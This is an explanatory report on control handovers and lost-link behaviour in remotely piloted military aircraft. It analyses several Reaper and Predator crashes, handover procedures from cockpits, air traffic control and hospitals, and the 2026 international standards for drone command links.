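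On 7 June 2016, a launch and recovery crew handed a Reaper over to a second crew above the Nevada Test and Training Range at 8,500 feet. The crews had discussed the handover by telephone beforehand, but according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash, no rule required them to discuss minimum altitudes. The first crew knew that the aircraft was holding 8,500 feet, and the second crew assumed that it would stay there. The second crew's control station had a stored minimum altitude of 9,000 feet.

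This value did nothing until the gaining pilot reached a step in the handover checklist that updates the contingency plan. The pilot changed one item in a menu, the heading to follow after a lost link, and the station sent the aircraft every value in the menu. The autopilot obeys whichever is higher, the altitude that the pilot has commanded or the minimum, so the aircraft began to climb. Flight data show the rest almost second by second:

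| Seconds after handover | Event |
|---|---|
| 68 | The pilot changes the heading, and the station also sends the 9,000-foot minimum |
| 93 | The sensor operator remarks that the aircraft is climbing |
| Moments later | The pilot switches to a manual mode, which turns off the altitude hold, the speed hold and the stall protection. Power drops to about 30% |
| 102 | The pilot identifies the minimum altitude as the cause and then cuts power to 6% to avoid gaining speed in the descent |
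| 114 | The crew changes the minimum to 8,000 feet |
| 124 | The pilot notices the falling airspeed and raises power to 97% |
| 129 | The crew's picture freezes |
| 156 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The pilot found the original mismatch within nine seconds of the sensor operator's remark, but by then the response had created a more dangerous one. When the pilot switched to manual mode, the aircraft's nose stayed at the 9.5 degrees it had reached in the climb. With the nose up and almost no power, the pilot was planning a descent and went back to the checklist. Visual and audible stall warnings came on, but the pilot did not react in time. The pilot told investigators, "At that moment in time I was prioritizing the [handover] checklist." Adding power without first following the stall recovery procedure sent the heavy, stalled aircraft into a spiral.

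This crew was also experienced. Both members were qualified instructors, and the sensor operator had more than 2,400 hours on the Reaper. The aircraft had no faults and carried out every command it received. The launch and recovery crew could see it on their screens almost until it hit the ground, but could not control it.

### Settings that nobody compared

In each case, what the aircraft did after the handover depended on a setting in the gaining station that differed from what the crew believed. The four differ mainly in how soon the setting took effect and who could have noticed:

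| Crash | Setting | When it took effect | First visible sign | Handover to crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Lever at fuel cut-off | At once | Engine-out warning among other messages | About 17 minutes |
| 2012 | Throttle calibration | About an hour later, without altitude hold | A dropping nose and a small "BETA" | 71 minutes |
| 2015 | Throttle calibration | At once | "Beta," seen by the losing crew | About 2 minutes |
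| 2016 | Minimum altitude | After 68 seconds, with the checklist | An unexpected climb | 2 minutes 36 seconds |

A handover briefing did little to reveal these settings, because the losing crew could describe only its own side. In 2012, the launch and recovery crew found no problems, which was strong evidence that the aircraft was sound. But the crew was equally likely to find no problems whether the gaining station's throttle was set correctly or not, so this finding should not have changed the probability that the setting was wrong. The uneventful hour that followed was no evidence about the throttle either, because with the altitude hold on, the aircraft would have flown the same way at either setting.

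When the aircraft behaved unexpectedly, the gaining crews misdiagnosed the cause. The Nogales crew suspected that a second console had frozen, the 2012 pilot suspected the automatic speed control, and the 2016 pilot thought at first that the aircraft was malfunctioning. Acting on these beliefs made things worse. The 2012 and 2016 pilots used the same emergency command, "landing configuration," which turned off the stall protection on aircraft that had no faults. The Nogales crew cut its own uplink while it still had a working console and an engine it could have restarted.

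The Reaper's automation had a limited role. It masked the throttle problem in 2012 and carried out an unnoticed instruction in 2016, but it did not choose a goal or make a judgement about its mission.

### Pilot error or organisational failure?

The investigators mostly emphasised the actions of individuals. The NTSB gave the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the lack of an instructor in the station as the probable causes of the Nogales crash. It listed the lockups, the manufacturer's maintenance and weak oversight by Customs and Border Protection as associated factors. The U.S. Air Force attributed the 2016 crash to the pilot's decision to prioritise the checklist and failure to respond properly to the stall. Its report describes the menu that sent every value at once and the lack of any rule about discussing minimum altitudes, but names neither as a cause.

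*Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), takes a different view of the Nogales crash. It sorts the causes into four levels, starting with the most direct: the unsafe acts of operators, the conditions that made those acts likely, failures of supervision, and the influence of the organisation. This method builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up.

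Carrigan and colleagues also found organisational problems. Pilots had no simulator in which to practise emergencies, it was unclear how two government representatives divided responsibility for approving pilots, and staff had grown complacent about maintenance and training. Nobody had done the kind of reliability analysis that would have revealed that the restart system stopped working when the engine stopped. Carrigan and colleagues describe the lever mistake as "mode confusion," in which a system behaves differently from what its user expects because the user has overlooked its current state. They argue that more training would not be enough, because even good operators make mistakes, and that designers should plan for those mistakes.

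They also argue that the NTSB missed many of the organisational causes. That criticism is fair of the agency's statement of probable cause, but less fair of its letter to Customs and Border Protection, in which the NTSB criticised the operator for never requiring a comprehensive safety assessment of the aircraft and for lacking the engineering expertise to check its contractor's maintenance. Only two of the 22 recommendations are for better pilot training. Most concern equipment, maintenance, oversight or coordination with air traffic control. The two analyses agree on most of the facts but differ over which to call causes.

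The aircraft would probably have landed safely if the pilot had matched the levers, if somebody had fixed the lockups, or if the instructor had been in the room, so asking which factor was necessary for the crash does not help much. A better reason to favour the organisational account is that the mistakes recurred. A console switch had already stopped an engine in 2004, and wrongly calibrated throttles reversed propellers in both 2012 and 2015. The crews were different, and some were highly experienced, so retraining one pilot would have left others exposed to the same hazard.

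There is still some case for holding crews responsible. In at least three of the four accidents, there were checklists that would have exposed the wrong setting. They were also quick to complete. After the 2012 crash, investigators watched an experienced crew complete the whole preparation with no advance notice, and the crew was ready to accept an aircraft in 13 minutes.

An organisational analysis of a single crash also has the benefit of hindsight. Carrigan and colleagues write that a breakdown at Nogales was "only a matter of time," given so many hidden weaknesses, but the aircraft had made 117 flights before the one that crashed. One crash cannot show which weaknesses mattered most, or how much safer the operation would have been if any one of them had been fixed.

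### What accident reports cannot show

This problem affects all four investigations. They start from a crash and work backwards, so they contain no information about handovers in which crews made the same mistakes and nothing happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crews skip the throttle check in 500 of 10,000 handovers, and two of those 500 end in a crash. The risk of a crash after a skipped check is then 0.4%. If crews had skipped the check 5,000 times with the same two crashes, the risk would be only 0.04%. The accident reports would look the same in either case, because each would describe a crash that followed a skipped check.

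Shortcuts may have been common. The U.S. Air Force learned in 2013 that crews sometimes prepared stations for one another, especially at airfields where an aircraft might return early. No Air Force instruction prevented this or set a common standard for doing it. Nobody appears to have counted how often it led to a wrong setting, or how often the next crew found and corrected one.

Handovers can also prevent accidents. One remote pilot told Hobbs's research team about a contingency plan that had gone out of date during a flight. If the link had failed, the aircraft would have flown into high ground on its way to the next waypoint. The link held, and the next crew noticed the mistake during the handover. Accident investigations would miss such a case because no accident occurred.

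Hobbs still has reasons to regard handovers as risky. They raise the risk of human error in air traffic control, aircraft maintenance and medicine, and the risk adds up over a long flight. If each handover had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, the chance over a flight with five handovers would be about 1 in 2,000. An air force would have to record all its handovers, including the uneventful ones, to find the true figure.

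Overall accident rates are easier to find, but they do not separate handovers from other causes. In 2015 the Air Force lost Reapers in accidents at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flying hours, according to figures cited by Hobbs. The rate for its crewed aircraft was 0.41, so Reapers were almost ten times as likely to be destroyed in an hour of flight. This was a significant improvement on earlier years. In the early 2000s, some remotely piloted aircraft had accident rates 30 to 300 times that of general aviation (mostly private and light commercial flying). Hobbs attributes the difference partly to uncertified components, a lack of backup systems, and designers who paid too little attention to the people at the controls.

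Newer figures are incomplete. From fiscal year 2015 to 2021, the Air Force averaged 7.2 serious Reaper accidents a year and lost nearly 4.6 Reapers a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). The Air Force had not updated its public Reaper data since then. The magazine counted at least 12 more accidents after October 2022, besides several aircraft that the Houthis and other militias had shot down. Without the hours flown, these counts do not give a rate to compare with 2015. Some of the losses also have purely mechanical causes, as the article's title indicates.

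The rate of the most serious accidents in US military aviation was 55% higher in fiscal year 2024 than four years earlier, according to Pentagon data in PBS News' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025). That figure covers military aircraft in general, so it does not show whether the gap between remotely piloted and crewed aircraft has narrowed since 2015.

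## What makes a handover safer?

Pilots and air traffic controllers have been taking over from one another for decades, and their procedures have much in common. Together they suggest that a safe handover has five parts:

1. The gaining crew sets its controls to match what the machine is doing.
2. The losing crew passes on the plan as well as the machine's present status.
3. The gaining crew explicitly accepts control, and the losing crew keeps it until then.
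4. The losing crew goes on watching for a while and can take control back.
5. The gaining crew checks that the machine has received its new instructions and is following them.

People can easily pass on the status during a handover and forget the plan. For example, "holding 12,000 feet" gives only the status, while "holding 12,000 feet until another aircraft has passed above" also gives the plan. A crew that knows the plan will realise that an unexpected climb is dangerous.

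Mismatched controls set off the four crashes of remotely piloted aircraft described earlier. In two of them, in 2015 and 2016, the fourth part was also missing. The crew handing over control could see the aircraft getting into trouble but could not take it back in time.

### Exchanging the controls in a cockpit

The simplest procedure is three short statements. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends it because many accidents had happened when pilots, particularly students and instructors, misunderstood who was flying. An instructor who wants the student to fly says, "You have the flight controls." The student replies at once, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first statement. The FAA also recommends looking to check that the other person has the controls.

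To return control, the two swap roles, and the student keeps flying until the instructor claims the controls. The rule also works when a message is lost. If the instructor doesn't hear the offer, the student gets no reply and keeps flying. If the student doesn't hear the reply, both have their hands on the controls, which is usually better than neither doing so.

A handover in flight training can still be dangerous. The FAA warns that anxious students can be "incredibly strong" and that an instructor may have to fight them for control. Instructors should guard the controls throughout and, if necessary, take them without the student's agreement and calmly announce it.

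*Assuming Control Of The Aircraft*, from a US Navy training manual, requires the same kind of three-way exchange, always with the word "controls," on every type of aircraft. Navy pilots fly with many colleagues of different experience, so shared wording helps prevent misunderstandings.

Messages alone cannot entirely remove the risk that two crews disagree about who has control. If a link can lose messages, no fixed number of acknowledgements can make both sides certain that they agree, because whoever sends the last one never knows whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Pilots in a cockpit can see whose hands are on the controls. Remote crews in a chat room cannot, but the downlink could show them which station's commands the aircraft is following.

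The cockpit procedure has no step for matching settings because it rarely needs one. The two sets of flight controls in a typical training aircraft are linked and move together, but those in separate ground control stations are not.

### Passing an aircraft between controllers

Air traffic controllers do not fly aircraft, but they are responsible for keeping them apart, and each controller looks after a block of airspace called a sector. The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification* sets out how an aircraft passes from one sector to the next:

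1. Before the aircraft reaches the boundary, the losing controller gives the gaining controller its position, identity and assigned altitude, along with any heading or speed restriction that the display does not show.
2. The gaining controller checks that the target on the radar screen is where the losing controller described it, or that the right computer label is attached to it.
3. The gaining controller states any restrictions needed for a safe entry and then accepts the aircraft, either by voice or through the computer system.
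4. The losing controller resolves any conflicts with other traffic in the old sector and has the pilot switch to the gaining controller's radio frequency.
5. If the aircraft comes from another facility and its radar identity is not unique, the gaining controller confirms it, for example by watching for a change in the code that the aircraft transmits.

The losing controller must complete the handover before the aircraft crosses the boundary. If nobody accepts the aircraft, the losing controller remains responsible for it and must keep it out of the next sector. Once the handover has begun, the losing controller needs the gaining controller's verbal approval to change the aircraft's path, altitude or speed. Otherwise the gaining controller could accept the aircraft based on outdated information. Even after the pilot has changed frequency, the losing controller must still deal with conflicts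 in the old sector.

Part of the checking is automatic. If two facilities' computers show different positions for an aircraft, a code appears beside it on the receiving controller's screen, and that controller must raise the discrepancy with the other facility before accepting control.

Controllers also relieve one another at the same desk. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), the rulebook for American controllers, divides this handover into four stages. In the first, the incoming controller reads the status displays, listens to the radio, matches the aircraft on the screen to their flight information, and tells the outgoing controller when to begin the briefing. Incoming controllers also pick up informal cues. AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard* describes one who notices on arrival whether colleagues are leaning back in their chairs or hunched over their screens.

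The losing controller then explains the weather, the traffic, which aircraft are in radio contact and anything abnormal, and answers every question. The gaining controller states that they have taken over, and the losing controller notes the time. Afterwards, the losing controller stays to check the notes and displays for omissions, watch how the position is running, and get help if the gaining controller needs it. Responsibility for the position moves at a single moment, but both controllers pay attention before and after it. They are equally responsible for making sure the briefing is complete.

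The FAA has added to this procedure over the years, sometimes in response to failures. *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011) revised it after several incidents in which controllers lost communication with aircraft. The current briefing has a separate item for weather, which the version in the FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) lacked. Since 9 July 2026, controllers must refer to their facility's checklist during the briefing. These changes show which omissions concerned the FAA, but not how many accidents the procedure has prevented.

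### What remote pilots reported

A ground control station can take control of an aircraft without anybody accepting it. In a case described by Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2016) in *The Cognitive Challenges of Flying a Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, a pilot preparing to take over turned an antenna towards the aircraft to receive its picture. Somebody had left the station's transmitters on, so the pilot also gained control immediately, without intending to.

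This was one of 90 incidents that 23 remote pilots recalled for NASA in groups of two or three. The researchers asked each pilot to describe a hazardous situation or error, and another that someone had corrected. Sixty of the incidents involved aircraft weighing between 2,000 and 15,000 pounds, a range that includes the Reaper. Control transfer was one of 12 kinds of problem the pilots described.

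Explicit acceptance has limits, because refusing a handover is only safe if somebody else still has control. In another incident, a pilot quoted in Hobbs's *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* arrived for a shift to find that the aircraft had lost its link and nobody had control of it. A colleague had programmed it to treat a lost link as acceptable for three hours. The arriving pilot was reluctant to take an aircraft when "I have no idea where it's at or what it is doing," but eventually did.

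NASA's approach goes back to the 1940s, when researchers asked pilots to recall their errors and found that many came from bad cockpit design. Their findings led to standard cockpit layouts. The method is good at revealing kinds of mistakes. But 23 pilots' memories of incidents they could make public cannot show how often each mistake happens or whether a remedy works.

The researchers used the incidents to help write 160 guidelines for control stations. One is to keep the controls for cameras and other payloads separate from those that affect flight safety, which would have ruled out the shared lever at Nogales. Hobbs also recommends that stations confirm to the pilot that a command has been received, which is the fifth part of a good handover.

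Hobbs describes two alternatives to the "break before you make" style of transfer, in which neither station can command the aircraft for a time. A seamless transfer would switch control instantly. In the "make before you break" style, both stations can command the aircraft during an overlap, so the pilots must coordinate to avoid sending commands at the same time. An overlap makes it easier for the crew giving up control to take the aircraft back, but only if both crews are clear about who is flying. A model for this is the cockpit exchange, in which one pilot flies while the other guards the controls.

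### Do structured handovers reduce errors?

Research on drone handovers is sparse. *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation* (Grindley, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 188 publications and included 52, which covered crewed aircraft, ships, robots, healthcare and air traffic control as well as drones. The proposed remedies were better displays, training, and changes to the automation and the organisation. The review concluded that the literature was still small and that researchers needed to better understand how much these remedies help drone operators.

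*Avoiding automation surprise*, by Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, examined a slightly different transfer, between a pilot and automation. Nine drone pilots each described one occasion when they had decided to intervene and another when the system had prompted them. Diagnosis took up a larger share of the accounts of prompted interventions, and four of those nine events began with a failed air data sensor. An alarm may not identify the cause of a fault, and the pilot cannot question the automation as they could a crew handing over control.

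The best measurements come from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at the end of a shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a method called I-PASS in nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct misunderstandings. The intervention also included training, and senior doctors observed handovers.

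Research staff looked for errors in 10,740 admissions before and after the change:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while non-preventable harm showed only a small change that was not statistically significant. This pattern supports the programme, because healthier patients or less thorough searching would probably have reduced all three figures. But the study had no separate control group, so other improvements may have contributed, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites when each was analysed separately. The study also cannot separate the effect of the five-part list from that of the training and observation.

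Starmer and colleagues later extended the programme to 32 hospitals and several medical specialties. They reported in 2023 that harmful events related to handovers fell by 47%, though this figure is weaker evidence because it relied on clinicians' own reports. The share of spoken handovers that included all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, so about a third were still incomplete.

These results give good reason to expect that a structured briefing would help people who supervise machines, at least with passing on the plan. They are much less informative about matching controls, because a doctor taking over a patient does not switch to a new set of controls. A briefing about the aircraft would not normally have revealed the wrong settings behind the four crashes. The 2016 crash is a partial exception, because a conversation about minimum altitudes might have exposed the difference. Doctors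 can also often telephone a colleague who has gone home, whereas a gaining crew may have only a couple of minutes to act.

### Workload and automatic matching

The main objection to longer procedures is that they add work when the crew taking control is busiest. The FAA accepts that relieving a controller "unavoidably provides workload." In the 2016 crash, the pilot was attending to the handover checklist while the aircraft stalled, so a longer checklist could have made things worse.

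Controllers can do some of the work before the handover starts. The FAA has them record important information as it comes up, and the controller taking over reads it before the conversation begins. *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions*, a guide for controllers, recommends that they consider splitting a sector before the handover if it will soon need splitting. It also advises against replacing everyone in a sector at once. A structured handover need not take much longer. In the 2014 hospital study, spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient with I-PASS and 2.4 minutes without. None of this helps much when the handover is itself an emergency, as it was in 2015.

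It is better to have the equipment compare control settings. Before opening its uplink, the gaining station could read the aircraft's current settings from the downlink, compare them with the commands it was about to send, and block the transfer until they agreed. It would need to compare the commands themselves rather than the lever positions, because in 2012 the throttle lever could be in a normal position while the station commanded full reverse thrust. The comparison should also include settings that have no immediate effect, such as a throttle that the autopilot is ignoring or a stored minimum altitude.

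Alternatively, the ground control station could adopt the aircraft's settings. It could keep the engine at its existing power and ignore the throttle lever until the pilot had moved it to the matching position. That would reduce the crew's work instead of adding a check. Engineers in industrial plants use a similar method, called bumpless transfer, in which the incoming controller copies the current output before taking over so that the output doesn't jump.

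Automatic matching depends on a working downlink and accurate sensors, and it cannot detect whether the aircraft's present altitude is the one the losing crew wanted. A strict block could also be dangerous if the losing station were failing, so crews would need an override. They might come to use it routinely, much as the staff at Nogales got used to restarting frozen consoles. The briefing and the period of joint watching would still be necessary.

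No public standard from 2025 or 2026 appears to require this kind of matching for remotely piloted aircraft. Hobbs lists as unanswered the question of how pilots should confirm that two stations' settings agree, and the FAA's 2026 change for controllers still relies on people using a checklist. The Air Force's move to flying the Reaper by satellite from take-off to landing reduces the problem by removing the two handovers near the airfield. At a shift change, a new crew in the same seats has the same levers and stored values, so it mainly needs to learn the plan.

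## What does an aircraft do when its link fails?

A remotely piloted aircraft can't directly detect whether its crew is still at the controls, because its receiver registers only whether valid commands are arriving. If they stop, the aircraft can't stay still and wait, as a factory robot could, so it needs stored instructions for the rest of the flight. A Reaper flies without any human control only when its link is lost. Even then, it follows a route that a person chose and makes no judgements about its mission.

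### From the first missed command to the ground

The control station normally transmits even when the pilot touches nothing, so the receiver can detect a gap in the uplink almost immediately. The aircraft waits before reacting because many gaps last only seconds. A turn, for example, can put a wing between the aircraft's antenna and the one on the ground. If the aircraft changed course at every gap, it would be a nuisance to its crew and to air traffic controllers.

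It therefore waits for a set time, which someone has to choose, before it treats the link as lost. During the wait it usually keeps following its last commands. At 100 metres per second, an aircraft flies one kilometre in a ten-second wait and six in a one-minute wait. In the three-hour wait that one of Hobbs's pilots encountered, it would fly 1,080 kilometres.

When the time is up, the aircraft starts its contingency plan. On a Reaper this is a list of waypoints, each with an altitude and other settings, such as whether the downlink transmitters are on. The crew also picks the waypoint where the aircraft joins the list. Meanwhile, the transponder can send the code 7400 to alert controllers that the aircraft has lost its link.

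The plan for a lost link should take the aircraft somewhere a crew can regain contact with it. The NTSB reported that, under the version the FAA had approved for the Predator B in 2006, the aircraft would fly to a set location and circle until the crew restored the link, or return to its starting point by itself. If neither worked, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route. Planners can make such a crash less dangerous by choosing a site in advance, away from people, and some aircraft carry equipment that ends the flight on purpose.

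### A decision made in advance

Whoever writes a contingency plan has to decide what the aircraft should do without knowing where it will be when the link fails, how much fuel it will have, or what will be in its way. Even an unchanged plan can go out of date as the aircraft burns fuel. Suppose the planned route is 1,200 kilometres long, which takes three hours and 20 minutes at 100 metres per second. An aircraft with six hours of fuel can finish the route and land, but three hours later it would have only three hours of fuel left and would crash before reaching the runway.

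Crews can correct for this by updating the plan during the flight, but an aircraft that has lost its uplink can only use the last plan it received.

A fixed plan also has an advantage over one that adapts to events, because air traffic controllers who know the route can clear other traffic from it. But someone has to tell them the route, and according to the NTSB, Customs and Border Protection routinely changed its plans before the Nogales crash without telling controllers.

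### The Reaper that flew back to its mission area

The most instructive lost-link accident is the loss on 6 May 2017 of the Reaper whose handover illustrated the normal procedure earlier. The aircraft was returning to an airfield in the US Central Command area. The launch and recovery pilot was new to the location and had 76 hours on the Reaper, so a much more experienced instructor was supervising. This account comes from the US Air Force, and times are in UTC.

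The crew took control at 20:03. Less than two minutes later, as the instructor watched, the pilot selected the second waypoint of a new contingency plan and sent the plan, which would have kept the aircraft near the airfield. The words "Emergency Mission Transmitting" appeared briefly on the pilot's lower display, and the pilot announced that the plan was sent. Data logs later confirmed that the aircraft never received it, but the investigation did not explain why.

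The message showed that the control station was transmitting, so the pilot could not have missed the menu item. But it would presumably have looked the same whether or not the plan arrived.

Forty-four seconds after sending the plan, the pilot began shutting down the satellite connection, including the modem. The mission crew could no longer monitor the aircraft or regain control of it.

The crew had other chances to replace the old plan. At 20:12 they ran a descent checklist that called for sending the plan "as required." The pilot then changed the plan's altitude to 5,000 feet, which takes effect only if the pilot sends the plan again. At 20:20 the pilot changed the starting point from the second waypoint to the first and told the others that the plan was "good." There is no evidence that the pilot sent the plan on any of these occasions. The pilot probably believed it was already on board.

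Two other Reapers were using the airfield. One took off at about 20:23, and the other powered up on the ground, where its crew set the transmitters to high power as part of a taxi checklist. The frequencies were correctly spaced, but the antennas of the two operations pointed roughly towards each other. At 20:25:13, when the aircraft was three or four nautical miles away, the landing crew's screens turned to static. The sensor operator twice asked over the radio for everyone to switch to low power. A reply came 50 seconds after the picture failed.

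Within about a minute of losing the downlink, the crew switched off the uplink, as the emergency procedure required. The aircraft should then have flown a short route near the airfield. Instead, it followed the mission crew's plan, climbing past 12,500 feet and flying away with its landing gear down.

That plan would have brought the aircraft home if the link had failed over the mission area. During the return flight, the mission crew kept moving the starting point forward to keep it ahead of the aircraft, but left the waypoints it had already passed in the plan. The aircraft nevertheless went back to the first of them. General Atomics found that the landing crew had updated the starting waypoint without uploading a new plan, which may explain this. "Waypoint one" was near the airfield in the pilot's plan but deep in the mission area in the plan on board.

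The landing crew tried different antenna settings, pointed the antenna by hand, and sent commands blind. A second crew tried from another control station. Neither crew could have restored the picture, because the old plan kept the C-band downlink transmitters off until near its end, close to the airfield. Keeping them off until then was standard practice for mission crews, but the landing crew did not know this at the time.

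The instructor then contacted the mission crew's organisation. The crew that had flown the aircraft earlier was unavailable, so another crew started the handover checklist and learned that the modem was off. Turning it back on required a command over the uplink, the link they were trying to replace.

Radar and another Reaper's camera kept tracking the aircraft, so people could see roughly where it was going, but they could not command it. It ran out of fuel and crashed at 22:38, two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft was worth $10.3 million.

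### Which step removed which safeguard?

| Time | Step | Safeguard removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20:03 | The mission crew leaves old waypoints in its plan | Enough fuel to complete the plan |
| Before 20:03 | The mission crew's plan turns the downlink transmitters off at the first waypoints | A picture that could return soon after a lost link |
| 20:04 | The new plan does not reach the aircraft | A route that stays near the airfield |
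| 20:05 | The pilot powers down the modem | Control by satellite |
| 20:13 | The pilot edits the plan without sending it again | Another chance to replace the old plan |
| 20:25 | Another Reaper transmits on high power | The crew's view of the aircraft |
| About 20:26 | The crew switches off the uplink | The crew's remaining control |

The U.S. Air Force named two causes: the interference and the failure to get a new plan to the aircraft. It listed the early shutdown of the modem and the undeleted waypoints as contributing factors. It reported no evidence that anyone had violated a directive.

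That last finding is hard to reconcile with the rest of the investigation, which states that the pilot was required to resend the plan after editing its altitude and did not, and classifies this as "procedure not followed correctly." The finding is fair for most of the other steps, though. The rules allowed the pilot to power down the modem before landing, mission crews commonly left old waypoints in place, and the procedure required the crew to cut the uplink.

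Each of these practices was reasonable only if another safeguard was working. Old waypoints do no harm if the landing crew replaces the whole plan. Mission crews can do without the modem if the landing crew keeps its own link. Cutting the uplink is sensible if the right plan is on board. The crew cut it to make the aircraft predictable, but they were wrong about which plan was on board, so the aircraft flew away.

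The accident also shows the limits of looking for one person to blame. The landing crew could not see the undeleted waypoints, and the mission crew could not see that its plan was still on board. Either crew could have prevented the loss, but neither had enough information to realise it needed to act.

### Should the crew have kept the uplink?

In hindsight, the crew would probably have done better to wait for the interference to pass. But keeping control of an aircraft without a reliable picture is also dangerous, as a crash 15 months earlier had shown.

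On 2 February 2016 a launch and recovery crew took over an MQ-1B Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, that was returning early because of a suspected engine fault. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that the turbocharger was underperforming, although the aircraft could still climb and accelerate. About six minutes after the handover, during the descent, the pilot selected landing configuration, which turned off the stall protection. Eight seconds later the video feed and instrument readings began to break up.

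The crew had lost only a usable downlink, although the pilot said that they had lost the link. The sensor operator tested the camera controls and they still worked, which suggested that commands were reaching the aircraft. The aircraft therefore never started its contingency plan, and kept responding to commands from a crew that had only intermittent and unreliable readings. A stall warning appeared less than a minute after the picture began to fail. The pilot's commands rolled and yawed the aircraft to the left, and it entered a spin and crashed about ten nautical miles from the base, damaging a field.

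The investigator blamed the crew for not running the checklist for a lost downlink. The failing turbocharger had distracted them, and both had less than six months' experience with launch and recovery. Someone had also been preparing to use a second ground antenna nearby, and the pilot, suspecting interference, asked for it to be turned off.

One crew lost an aircraft after cutting the uplink, and another after keeping it. Let *p* be the probability that the right plan is on board and will bring the aircraft back safely, and *q* the probability that the crew can keep it safe without a picture until the downlink returns. If the wrong plan would mean losing the aircraft, the crew should cut the uplink when *p* is greater than *q*. The 2017 crew had reason to think that *p* was close to one, and the procedure was sound given that belief, but they could not check it once the screens had failed.

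The right time to check the stored plan is earlier, while both channels work. The aircraft could send the plan back over the downlink, and the control station could show it on a map beside the one the pilot intended to send. In 2017 the crew had about 20 minutes between the handover and the loss of the picture, and such a display would have exposed the mistake during that time.

### When the stored plan does not run

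A contingency plan is software, and it can fail. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing more than a ton, at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off the operators lost the link, according to FlightGlobal. The helicopter was programmed to return to base, but it flew north-northwest. It travelled 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around the capital, according to a Navy captain quoted in The Register's *Robot kill-chopper goes rogue above Washington DC!* (2010).

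The operators regained control by moving to another ground control station, which took about half an hour, according to a New York Times account cited in IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course*. The Navy said it had notified the FAA and that the helicopter was still about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The Navy blamed a software anomaly and restricted flights of that type of helicopter.

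This failure is worse for a supervisor in one respect than an outdated plan, because anyone with a copy of an outdated plan can still predict where the aircraft will go. If the software doesn't follow the plan at all, even the crew that wrote it has to rely on radar. The Fire Scout's operators were fortunate that a second station could still reach the aircraft.

A more recent loss is harder to interpret. On 9 April 2026 an MQ-4C Triton, a Navy surveillance drone worth about $240 million, disappeared over the Persian Gulf. Ynetnews' *High-end $240 million US drone crashes off Hormuz; circumstances under review* (2026) reports that, in flight-tracking data analysed by CNN, the drone sent the lost-link code, 7400, and about 70 minutes later the general emergency code, 7700. It fell from a cruising altitude of about 50,000 feet to below 10,000 before contact ended. In a public entry reproduced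 in 45eNord.ca's *Le crash du drone de surveillance MQ-4C Triton de la marine* (2026), the Naval Safety Command confirmed only that the aircraft had crashed without injuring anyone, and withheld the location.

A week after the crash, the Navy was still investigating and had not said whether an attack or a malfunction caused it. The lost link may have contributed to the crash, or one fault may have broken the link and later brought the aircraft down. The codes gave anyone watching more than an hour's notice that something was wrong.

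### What the civil rules require in 2026

International rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. They cover civil aircraft, so they would not have applied to the military flights above. Countries apply them through national law. Fiji's regulator, CAAF, for example, issued its own version of the link standards in *SD-ATELCOM Vol VI, Edition 1.0* (2025). A country whose rules differ from an ICAO standard must notify ICAO.

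The link standards are in ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), which became applicable on 26 November 2026. They cover equipment and procedures for links through ground antennas or satellites. A paper published by the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, lists the security requirements: a link must authenticate its messages, protect them from alteration, and reject commands that an attacker has recorded and resent.

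ICAO has not yet settled how well a link must perform. Eugenio Diotalevi, who represents air traffic controllers on ICAO's panel for remotely piloted aircraft, reported in April that the agency had agreed to publish initial values for particular kinds of operation, especially over the high seas. In *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), he warns that link delays may force controllers to keep these aircraft further from other traffic, particularly near airports. That would undercut the panel's assumption that controllers could treat them like any other aircraft.

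The panel approved its remaining standards in March 2026. They include a radio phrase, "LOST C2 LINK" (C2 means command and control), for use when a military aircraft intercepts a drone and the two sides share no common language. They also include a warning to interceptors that a drone's collision-avoidance system stays active during a lost link. A fighter that flies alongside for a closer look could therefore cause the drone to turn away without a command. According to Diotalevi, ICAO's secretariat had the panel check its standards for gaps and consistency in a tabletop exercise, but asked it not to question whether the provisions were safe.

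In 2024, ICAO adopted separate standards for operators in Part IV of Annex 6. These will require anyone who operates remotely piloted aircraft internationally to hold a specific certificate. They were also due to apply from 26 November 2026, but ICAO's Air Navigation Commission recommended waiting until November 2030. EU countries prepared to support a postponement at the ICAO Council's spring session, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026). If the Council agreed, the standards for links will apply four years before those for the companies using them.

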